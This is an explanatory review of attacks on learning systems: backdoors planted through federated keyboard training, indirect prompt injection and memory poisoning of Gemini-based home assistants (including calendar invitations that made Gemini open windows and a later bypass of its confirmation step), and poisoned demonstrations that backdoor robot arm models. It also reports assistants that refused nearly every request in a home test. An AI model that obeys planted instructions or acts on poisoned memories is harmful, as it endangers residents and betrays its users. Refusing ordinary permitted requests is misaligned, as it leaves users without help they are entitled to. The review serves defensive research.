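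That assumes no honest updates counteract the attack, but some do when users type the trigger phrase and end it differently. If 50 honest updates in each round pushed at full length in exactly the opposite direction, they would easily outweigh ten attackers, but 100 attackers would still win by 0.05 per round. Few honest updates counteract the attack when the phrase is rare, so a small group of attackers can choose a rare phrase and make up for their numbers by continuing for more rounds.

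Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested clipping, which limits the length of each phone's update, with 1,000 phones per round and random noise added to the average. The attack still worked for some phrases if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the phones in the round. With the limit at 15, it failed for five of the ten phrases because those backdoors needed longer updates. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the attack entirely but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

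### Medians and random noise

A server can also use robust averaging, which replaces the average with a rule whose result a few extreme values can't move far. Suppose five phones propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 100 to the same weight. Their average is 20.16, but the median is 0.2. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, gives about 0.23.

Taking the median works well if honest phones send mostly similar updates, but keyboard users don't write alike. If 300 phones out of 1,000 raise the weight for a new slang word and the other 700 leave it alone, the median change is zero and the model never learns the word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, even without an attack, a model trained with medians predicted 16.2% of words correctly, against 19.3% with ordinary averaging. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem for connected devices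 in general. When users' data differ a lot, honest updates look like outliers, which makes malicious ones harder to pick out.

Krum, one of the robust rules, even helped the attacker. It keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Honest updates scatter widely, so if the attacker submits several nearly identical updates close to the current model, Krum will very probably choose one of them, and the attacker doesn't need to enlarge it.

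Differential privacy also involves clipping, though for a different purpose. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any resulting model only slightly, so that nobody can work out from the model what that person typed. To achieve this, the training software clips each update to length C and adds random noise to the total. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google did this with 6,500 phones per round. The noise in any one direction was typically about 7C, seven times the most that a single phone could contribute.

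The noise hides one person well but offers much less protection against a group. If an attacker controlled 1% of those 6,500 phones, the 65 phones could together push by 65C, about nine times the typical noise. This comparison is rough because the real algorithm links the noise in one round to the noise in others. A coordinated push also adds up over many rounds, while random noise tends to cancel out.

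The Gboard results correct the 2018 finding about accuracy. In a live test, users picked the US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of a neural model without differential privacy, but the US English model was 0.11% more accurate, so there was practically no difference. Larger rounds probably account for much of this, since the same amount of noise affects the combined update from 6,500 phones less than one from 1,000. Xu and colleagues also trained the models on public web text first. Google has since required differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard. However, Xu and colleagues measured privacy and typing quality, not how well these settings stop a backdoor.

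### Adding up updates that nobody can read

An update can reveal what the user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words from individual updates with high accuracy, often in the right order. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. A server that can inspect individual updates for poisoning can therefore also recover words from people's messages.

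Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its own number and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 33. A then sends the server 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 33 = −10, and C sends 1 − 20 − 33 = −52. Each number looks random, but the three add up to 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1.

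If phone C is malicious and uses 1,001 instead of 1, the total becomes 1,012. The server may detect that the total is unusual, but it can't identify the phone responsible or remove that phone's contribution. It can't compute a median or a trimmed mean either, because both require the individual values.

Clipping has the same problem. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, each phone clips its own update before disguising it, and a hacked phone can skip that step. Secure aggregation also limits the size of an update, because its numbers wrap round at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. But that value has to be large enough to hold the sum of all the honest phones' updates, so a single hacked phone could still shift a weight about as far as all of them together.

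Secure aggregation was less common than this debate suggests. Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty models but used secure aggregation for only two, those for US English and the Spanish of Spain, because it slowed training noticeably. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine industrial platforms, of which only four support it. The other five are free to inspect updates but may not do so, since seven of the nine list no protection against poisoning.

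### How many phones could an attacker control?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered it impossible to keep every malicious phone out of a group of millions. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues replied that the share of phones an attacker controls matters more than whether an attacker is present, and that laboratory studies set that share far too high. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

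Earlier studies of attacks that lower a model's accuracy typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and gave the attacker 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker could buy cheap phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of infected ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and keep up with every change to Google's training software. Anyone able to do all this could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider might reach a large share of phones more easily, but could probably take over the training server as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most about 0.1% of phones, or control the training itself on at most about 0.01%.

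They then tested attacks at these levels with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants. With clipping, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when the attacker controlled 1% of the participants. The results for plain averaging are less clear. According to the paper's introduction, attackers with 0.01% of the participants cut the accuracy of a handwriting model from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the results section puts the loss at about two points. A ten-point loss would be serious for a product, so the claim that real systems are robust depends mainly on the results with clipping.

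The argument also has a gap, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that make a model worse in general and left out backdoors. The eight phones in the Reddit experiment were 0.01% of the total, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic, and they were enough to plant a backdoor when the server used plain averaging. With clipping, the attacker needed 5% of the phones in a round, which is 500 times as large a share.

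The billion installations are also a poor guide to the cost of an attack, because Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. Xu and colleagues estimate that the group for European Portuguese had only about 830,000 phones. Controlling 0.01% of them would take 83 phones and cost roughly $2,100 at $25 each. Controlling 5% would take 41,500 phones and cost about $1 million, not counting the much harder work of breaking into them and running them unnoticed. Attacking the model for a small language is therefore cheap only if updates have no size limit.

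Later research has not settled on a realistic number of malicious participants. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows for up to eight out of 20. Dao and colleagues use a Reddit test with the same 83,293 participants but assume that the attacker controls 10% of them, about 8,300 phones instead of eight. They also found mistakes in the code behind earlier studies, which made some published success rates too high. Most image attacks added the trigger after the software had converted the picture into the model's internal format, which nobody could do with a real photograph. In one case, the poisoned pictures contained impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected them.

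Ordinary training settings also affect how well backdoor attacks work. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports tests with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the model's weights. Raising it tenfold for the honest participants cut the highest success rates of three attacks by 32, 41 and 52 percentage points, but cut a fourth attack's by only four points. Higher learning rates for honest participants also made it easier for the model to unlearn a backdoor afterwards.

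Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the dispute directly. They point out that many studies place a fixed number of attackers in every round, although a real server picks phones at random. If the server picks ten participants out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four of the ten. A particular phone has only a 0.001% chance of being picked for five particular consecutive rounds. Under more realistic conditions, many attacks became unstable, failed, or noticeably damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, but several backdoors still worked on some image and text tasks.

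These findings support Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that an attacker is likely to control few phones. They are weaker evidence that a system without clipping is safe, because model replacement needed only one phone in one round.

### How Google trains the keyboard now

Google has since moved the training off the phones. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected trusted execution environments to play a larger role. These are protected areas of a processor that keep their memory secret even from whoever runs the machine, and that let others verify which program is running inside. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google has built with these environments and now uses for Gboard.

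A phone in this system encrypts its training data before uploading them. It first checks a public log for the software of the service that manages the keys and for a policy that contains the exact training program, then encrypts the data and ties them to that policy. The key service runs in protected hardware and releases the decryption key only to the programs named in the policy. Anyone can read the training program in the log. It runs entirely inside the protected hardware, including the steps for differential privacy, and releases only models that carry the privacy guarantee.

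The change made training faster and brought in more people. Under the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days, and many others never received a task or couldn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, it matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. Its privacy loss, measured by the formal budget used in differential privacy, was about a third of the existing model's.

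Daly and colleagues don't test the system against poisoning, but its design prevents the 2018 attack. A hacked phone no longer computes an update, so it can't multiply one by 100 or skip the clipping. The attacker can still poison the data by uploading invented text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report in their results section that data poisoning requires 2.5% of participants, which would be about 445,000 phones among 17.8 million uploads. This is only a rough guide, because the 2.5% figure comes from a different model and a simple form of poisoning.

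The old server also tended to pick phones that were often available, which would have favoured an attacker who kept hacked phones plugged in all day. The new server uses every upload equally often. In 5,000 rounds of training for the English model, no phone's data was used more than three times, compared with a maximum of eight in the old system.

Privacy still limits inspection, because no employee can decrypt the uploads to look for suspicious text. The training program could in principle scan them inside the protected hardware and drop the suspicious ones without showing them to anybody. This would give the server a check that secure aggregation ruled out, but Daly and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

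The public log also serves to prove that training protects privacy, not that the model is harmless. Google's engineers can load unpublished settings and code for processing each user's data while the program runs. Outside auditors can check that nothing loaded this way breaks the privacy guarantee, but an insider could plant a backdoor this way without breaking it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the protected hardware also has known weaknesses.

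## A home assistant that acts on and remembers what it reads

A phone keyboard changes its suggestions when Google sends it a model with new weights. A home assistant built on a large language model, which is a model trained to continue text, can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. The model bases each answer on a single stretch of text called the context, which contains the maker's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request and anything the assistant has just looked up, such as emails or calendar entries.

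Training teaches the model to follow instructions in its context, but the model can't reliably distinguish who wrote each part. It may carry out an order in a calendar entry as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant, which instead reads the attacker's text while handling the victim's own request. The assistant acts through tools, which are programs that read the calendar, switch on the lights or save a note. A planted order can therefore make it change the heating or save something to its memory.

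### The calendar attack on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested such attacks on three assistants that use Google's Gemini models: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts. In the attacks on home devices, the attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with an order in its title. Some calendar settings accept invitations only from known senders, but a former partner or a colleague may count as known. When the victim later asks about the week's appointments, the calendar tool returns the titles and the order enters the assistant's context.

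Google had guarded against part of this. Gemini divides its work among several agents, each with its own tools, and only a central model, the orchestrator, can start an agent. The calendar agent therefore can't start the agent that controls Google Home, but its output goes to the orchestrator, which can. The planted text instructed the orchestrator to wait until the user said something like "thank you" and then start the Google Home agent. In separate tests, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights after the user thanked it. Other attacks in the study deleted appointments, started a video call and sent the subject line of an email to an outside server.

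The researchers rated 14 such scenarios by combining impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. They rated opening the windows "critical" because somebody could photograph the resident, and the risk of burglary "severe". They rated the boiler and the lights "high". Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. As the study describes it, a typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". This score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. The study gives no success rates and doesn't estimate how often anyone tries such attacks. It reports that 73% of the threats rate between high and critical, but in its own list the figure is 10 of 14, or 71%.

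Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a reply printed with the study, Google says it extended user confirmation to device control, improved its checks on links and added classifiers (models that screen incoming text for malicious instructions). It then reran the original attacks with many variations. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

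### One reply, one session or until someone deletes it

Some injected text affects only one reply. The assistant might read out a false message, then answer the next question normally. This isn't learned behaviour, if that term means behaviour that comes from data or stored experience. The model learned to follow instructions during training, and in this case it followed the attacker's instructions, but it keeps nothing from them afterwards.

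The order triggered by a "thank you" lasts longer, because the invitation's title stays in the context for the rest of the session. In another scenario, the planted text was an instruction to recommend an investment in every later reply. "Temporary instruction" is a better description of this than "learning". The planted text changes later behaviour, as learning would, but a new session starts without it.

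Many assistants also save facts about the user and add them to the context of later sessions. Morgan (2026), in *I’m always forgetting where I put my things*, describes using Gemini's memory to keep track of household items. Diaz (2026) reported in *Gemini's memory isn't looking so bad now* that in July Google was still improving its home assistant's memory. If planted text gets the assistant to save a false fact, that fact can influence later sessions until somebody deletes it. This can fairly be called learned behaviour, as with the doorbell camera that stored new pictures of a face. Unlike a backdoor trained into a model's weights, a false memory is often a plain sentence that the device's owner can read.

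Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of memory poisoning but didn't demonstrate the attack, because another researcher had already done so on Gemini. They gave it the lowest risk of all 14 scenarios because they considered only its use for disinformation. A false memory that led the assistant to unlock doors or send out files would score much higher on their scale.

### How often poisoned memories work

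The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps separately on six models. They paired news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with 700 invented facts about the user. Of these facts, 500 were about things like preferences and beliefs, and 200 were meant to change how the assistant uses its tools. The user asked the assistant about a document containing hidden text, which was meant to make the assistant save the invented fact. Another language model had refined the hidden text by trial and error.

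| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false fact about actions | Acted on it in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The memory system retrieved the false entry in at least 90% of later sessions on the same subject, but in at most 18% of unrelated ones. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and in 3% to 66% of related tasks with tools. It succeeded in at most 1% of unrelated conversations and at most 5% of unrelated tasks with tools. A false memory about the bedroom window would therefore probably have little effect until someone asked about windows.

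The careful wording mattered a great deal for some models. A simpler attack, which put the false fact in an invented user review, got GPT-5.5 to save a false preference in 4.2% of trials, Claude in none and DeepSeek in 79%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested attacks on the public websites, where 24 of 25 worked on each of ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these results confirm that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often it does. The tasks with tools ran in a simulated environment for software agents rather than a real home.

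Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single piece of poisoned text through a longer series of tasks. In each of 155 series, they inserted the text once, into the result of one tool, and the assistant then continued with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging work. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, and adapting the text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. The false instruction could also spread, because an assistant that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, and the instruction then exists in two entries.

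Without defences, ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) followed poisoned memories in 55% to 67% of cases, while still completing over 90% of normal tasks. Text that arrived through tools or from other agents did more damage than text from the user. This is a concern for a home assistant because it receives emails, messages and device reports through tools.

An earlier attack, MINJA (2025), which plants memories just by sending the agent queries, had an even higher success rate of 76.8%, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026). But *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that MINJA's results came largely from idealised or controlled settings.

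### Asking before the window opens

Asking the user to confirm a physical action can stop a planted order even if no software recognises the text as malicious. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives the example of Gemini listing calendar events and asking the user before it deletes them.

One of the three researchers behind the calendar study, Or Yair, later got past this defence. The old delayed orders now failed every time, but he found that Gemini could be led to treat a user's "yes" to a harmless-sounding question as consent to something else (The Hacker News, 2026). This again let him control windows, boilers and lights, and also save a false memory to the user's whole account. The planted text arrived in ordinary message notifications (SecurityWeek, *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*). Yair reported the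 attack in August 2025, and Google patched it in November by improving its classifiers. There is no evidence that criminals ever used it.

The episode casts doubt on an estimate in the calendar study. Nassi and colleagues had calculated that five defences together, including confirmation, would reduce the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. Google's defences were not exactly those five, but Yair beat them about two months after Google described them, without seeing their internal workings.

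A spoken "yes" is weak consent because the attacker can influence the question the assistant asks. A button in the phone app should be harder to fake if ordinary software writes its label from the actual command, such as "Open bedroom window". But the button would be little use to someone driving.

An assistant can also ask too many questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, acted out 17 short scenes in a home, including television speech, conversations between people and a real fall. Only three called for the assistant to act. One model, which takes in sound and video directly, asked the user a question in 14 to 17 of the scenes, depending on how much extra information it had. When the researchers repeated one test with different random settings, the model's decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes, so its questions reflected instability more than caution. Models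 that worked mainly from the pictures refused nearly everything, and no version responded to the fall. A program that always refused would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of whether an assistant is useful. The test was very small, and nobody in it was trying to defeat the assistant.

### Keeping commands apart from other text

Another defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues put marks around all outside text and added a strict reminder to save nothing from it. On Kimi, this cut the attack's success rate at saving false preferences from 95.0% to 4.8%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded only 3.2% of the time. On GPT-5.4, however, the original attack still succeeded 69.6% of the time with the same marks, and the adapted one 84.0%.

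They also tried optimised warnings without the marks. With these, the original attack on Kimi succeeded in 6.2% of trials, so the two defences would have looked about equally effective in a test with a fixed attack. But the adapted attack got past the warnings in 64.6% of trials.

Google saw the same effect in its own tests, where attacks that adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences were more successful in 16 of 24 cases, SecurityWeek reported. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that keeps attacking Gemini to find weaknesses, and the company trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks that worked. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

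Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter separation that relies on ordinary software instead of the model's judgement. Once the assistant has read outside data, the software would stop it from starting another agent or saving a memory unless the user confirms. This would have blocked the attack that went from the calendar to the windows. It would also interrupt a reasonable request such as "warm up the house before I get back from my last appointment", which needs both the calendar and the heating. Nassi and colleagues estimated the benefit of such rules but didn't measure it.

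### Labelling each memory with its source

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences for an assistant's memory by whether they act when the assistant saves an entry, retrieves it or is about to use it. Checking an entry's wording as it is saved fails against plain lies, because a false note that the bins go out on Thursday, for example, contains nothing suspicious. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of injected instructions refused none of 360 false memories, because they contained no instructions. These false memories made up 1.2% of the stored text and removed two-thirds of the memory's value.

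The alternative is to record where each memory came from, as a maker can do for training data. This record is hard to use well. *Utility Under Attack* tested a system that ranks memories by how closely they match the user's question and adds a bonus for trusted sources. The bonus worked no better than no defence. Suppose the owner's note matches a question at 0.6 and the attacker has worded a false note to match at 0.9. A bonus of 0.2 would still leave the owner's note below the false one. A bonus of 0.4 would put it first, but would also push useful messages from outside down the ranking.

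*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* uses a minimum instead:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If a stranger's message gets 0.2 for its source and 0.9 for its confident wording, its overall score is the lower of the two, 0.2, so an attacker can't raise it by making the wording more convincing. An average would give 0.55. The low score also carries over to anything the assistant derives from that message.

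Showing the labels to the model may not be enough. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested six models with labels alone and with software that enforces the labels. Labels alone were nearly sufficient for four models and clearly insufficient for the other two. Even when nobody is attacking, enforcement makes the assistant lose some details and sometimes ask about things it already has right. If the assistant merges the owner's statement "I get up at seven" with a detail from an email, the merged entry counts as untrusted, and an assistant that follows the label will ask the owner again.

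*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that even if each memory is signed, a hijacked plugin with permission to write can sign false ones. Signing firmware has the same limit. There is also less evidence on how well source labels work against adaptive attackers than there is for marks around outside text. *Utility Under Attack* did not tune its false statements against any defence, and had not yet tested its filter against an attacker who adapts to it.

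### Reading and deleting memories

An owner who finds a false memory can delete it without retraining anything. If the assistant stores its memories in the owner's account, as Gemini does, one deletion should correct every device that uses the account. But the owner has to recognise the entry as false. In Yair's demonstration, Gemini stored the victim's name as "Danny", which most people would notice. A note that the owner likes the bedroom window open in the evening could pass for something they once said. The studies by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measured what the models did, not whether people would spot the false entries, so it remains unknown how well inspection would work against a careful attacker.

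Deleting one entry may also leave copies behind if the assistant has already acted on it and saved a record. Yair's attack could also set up a recurring task, which someone deleting memories might overlook. Removing everything that came from a malicious source would be more thorough, but *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that this works only if the assistant keeps the source labels when it writes its own notes. If memories expire automatically, the owner doesn't have to watch for planted ones, but true facts are deleted too.

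## Robots trained on demonstrations recorded by others

An owner can delete a false memory from a home assistant, but a response trained into a model's weights is much harder to remove. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered the consequences for customers who pay somebody else to train a model. Their example was a classifier of American traffic signs that read signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. A customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, credit *BadNets* with the first systematic description of backdoors in neural networks.

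The sign classifier only gave a wrong answer, which another system would have to act on. Newer robot models produce the robot's movements directly, and they learn to do so from recordings that often come from strangers.

### From camera pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Many of these models also take in the arm's joint positions. For an arm with a gripper, the output for one step can be seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes the next step.

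These models learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through a task while a computer records the video, the instruction, the joint positions and the commands. The model learns to predict the commands from the other data. OpenVLA, a free model with seven billion weights, learned from 970,000 demonstrations. Most robot owners couldn't record that many, so they download such a model and fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of recordings for their own tasks. LIBERO, the simulated test that most of the research uses, provides 500 recordings for each group of ten tasks.

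A poisoned recording pairs a trigger with the commands the attacker wants. The model can then learn both the normal behaviour and the triggered one, as the doorbell camera did with the umbrella.

### Making a robot fail

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who runs the training, for example a company that sells training as a service. The attacker first changes the part of the model that processes pictures, so that a trigger shifts that part's output far from the normal range. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean recordings only. Because the rest of the model is never trained on the shifted output, when the trigger appears the robot arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses the object. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of its tasks without a trigger. It completed at most 5% when the camera picture contained the trigger, which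 was a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick.

The same paper reports that simply poisoning the data failed, because the arm then completed no tasks even without the trigger. The problem may have been that the poisoned data paired the trigger with random movements. Later experiments with poisoned data succeeded. In one of them, *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found random movements hard to learn, and instead reversed every movement in the poisoned recordings. On one model, this consistent pattern raised the attack success rate from 68–76% to about 90% and also improved performance on normal tasks.

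In an attack by Guo and colleagues, the trigger is a slight shift in the robot arm's usual starting position, so nothing unusual appears in front of the camera. The attacker alters 10 of the 100 recordings for each task and needs no access to the owner's model. They tested the attack on a cheap real arm with five models and five tasks, such as opening a drawer. When the arm started in the trigger position, it failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. They say they ran 100 trials per task, which can't produce a figure like 98.3% unless they averaged several runs, but the effect is far too large for that to matter.

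Making a robot fail is an easy goal for an attacker because robots often fail anyway. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an OpenVLA model with no backdoor failed in 32.3% of simulated runs with the trigger object in view. An attack success rate that counts every failure therefore includes some that the attack did not cause.

### Making a robot do something else

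Making the arm complete a different task is harder, since it must then reach, grasp, carry and release correctly. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attacks on robot models, introduces an attack of this kind called BackdoorVLA. Its trigger is an object on the table plus the word "magic" in the instruction. With 4% of the recordings poisoned, three models carried out the attacker's task in an average of 58.4% of simulated runs. On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded in 50% of trials, and the arm completed its normal task in 60%.

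In simulation, the word alone worked better (66.7%) than the object alone (46.2%) or both together. A word is probably easier to learn because it is identical every time. But the attacker has to get the word into the user's instruction, while an object only has to be on the table.

Huang and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned recordings to 1%. Their attacker also controls the training and can adjust the trigger object's look, size and position until the model responds strongly to it. Clean and poisoned recordings change separate sets of added weights, so that the clean recordings don't override the effect of the few poisoned ones. The attacker merges the two sets at the end of training. In simulation, the models completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs. The best earlier attack succeeded in 15.5% with the same number of poisoned recordings and ordinary training on mixed data.

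They then trained a real robot arm on two poisoned recordings and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup stood on the table, the arm placed it on a white plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials, and failed its proper task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an arm with no backdoor, so a customer would hardly notice the backdoor.

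The ground a robot walks on can also act as a trigger. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) simulated a four-legged robot whose planner, a model that reads maps and sensor summaries, chooses where to walk next. Walking over a patch of small stones produced an unusual pattern of foot pressure, and the planner then sent the robot towards a blue cylinder that stood for a person. Collisions and sudden stops also cause odd pressure readings, so Zhang and colleagues included many such readings in the training data, paired with harmless targets. On stored test prompts, the planner chose the attacker's target in 61 of 80 cases with the stones, 6 of 80 with other odd readings and 1 of 80 in normal walking. They describe the test prompts as held out, but the training set used all 124 trigger examples in their collection, and they don't explain where the 80 trigger prompts used for testing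 came from. They also give no success rate for complete walks.

Syeda and Elmahallawy added a way to turn the backdoor off. In one version, the backdoor requires both a certain starting position and a code word in the instruction. A second code word keeps the arm working normally even in that position. Another version also requires a pattern in the camera image. With 20% of the recordings poisoned, these two attacks succeeded in 63% to 71% of cases, and in none when the instruction contained the second code word.

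These cases are recorded camera frames, not robot runs. Syeda and Elmahallawy gave the model 100 frames and counted an attack as successful if the model's first predicted movement was close enough to the attacker's. One success rate fell from 67% to 44% with a stricter limit and rose to 83% with a looser one. Their demonstration on a physical arm followed a script and didn't use a poisoned model. The models completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks. Syeda and Elmahallawy describe clean-task performance as perfect, but only in the sense that no clean frame set off the backdoor.

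The table puts the six experiments side by side. Their success rates don't form a ranking, because each counts something different.

| Experiment | Attacker controls | Trigger | Poisoned share | Tested on | With the trigger | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | All training | Object or patch in view | No limit | Simulation | Fails in 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Li and colleagues | Data, object and instruction | Object and word | 4% | Real arm | Does attacker's task in 50% | 60% |
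| Guo and colleagues | Data and starting position | Starting position | 10% | Real arm | Fails in 89.5–98.3% | 79–97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data and terrain | Foot pressure | 4.6%, or 30% after repetition | Stored prompts | Picks attacker's target in 76% | 99% harmless choices |
| Huang and colleagues | Data, object and training | Designed object in simulation, blue cup on real arm | 1% | Real arm | Does attacker's task in 57.5% | 60% |
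| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Data, starting position and instruction | Position and word, in one version also a picture pattern | 20% | Recorded frames | First movement matches in 63–71% | 83–91% |

### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

If five poisoned recordings among 500 are enough for an attack to succeed, an attack on a dataset of 50,000 may need 500, or still only five. Adding clean data hardly helps the owner unless the number needed grows with the size of the dataset.

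For language models, the evidence suggests that planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents. In the October 2025 paper *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents planted the same backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase.

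The robot experiments can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned recordings or on their number, because they change both together. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 2% to 10%, the attack's success on OpenVLA rose from 61% to 76%, with nearly all of the increase occurring by 4%. But the number of poisoned recordings also rose fivefold. A better test would mix the same ten poisoned recordings with 500, then 5,000, then 50,000 clean ones.

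There are good reasons to doubt that the language-model result applies to robots. Almost any output will do as gibberish, but a robot must get a long series of movements right to complete a task. Huang and colleagues found that even the weaker attacks nearly always made the arm reach for the trigger object, but the arm then failed at later steps. In one attack, half of all runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Unlike a trigger phrase, which is the same in every document, a trigger object such as a mug also looks different from every angle. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail may therefore need far fewer recordings than one who wants it to do a particular task.

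The movements the attacker wants from the robot may explain another large gap in results. When Huang and colleagues reran BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with 1% poisoned data, it succeeded in 10.6% of runs, compared with the 61% that Li and colleagues reported at 2%. Halving the share of poisoned data seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues took the attacker's movements from the benchmark's own recordings, so the model may already have learned to perform them from the clean data.

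It isn't obvious how to count poisoned data. A 30-second recording with 20 commands a second contains 600 training examples, so five recordings contain 3,000. Zhang and colleagues had 124 trigger examples among 2,686, or 4.6%. They then raised the share to 30% without any new examples by using each trigger example six times and leaving out some of the clean data.

### Who could supply the recordings

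The technician in Guo and colleagues' scenario has a plausible reason to touch the arm, because calibration involves setting its joints to fixed positions. The technician could also damage the arm directly, but a backdoor acts later and looks like a malfunction. To use one, the technician or an accomplice would also have to alter the training recordings. Someone who publishes recordings online could alter them without entering the building, but would need another way to set the arm's starting position.

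The more recordings an owner has to check, the harder it is to catch the poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues left the original instructions in place, so a poisoned video shows the arm moving a cup when the instruction asks for a bowl. Someone who watched all 202 recordings for a task would have a good chance of noticing the two bad ones, but watching 970,000 recordings of 30 seconds each would take about 8,000 hours. The reversed movements in Guo and colleagues' data don't show in the video. Software that compares the commands with the recorded joint positions should find them, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

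An outside training company or the publisher of a free base model is in a stronger position to attack, because the owner may never see the training data and nothing has to get past a reviewer. Both the 1% attack and *BadVLA* require this kind of control over training. The very low share of poisoned recordings in the 1% attack is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker who runs the training can usually add as many as they like.

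### Changes of light and viewpoint

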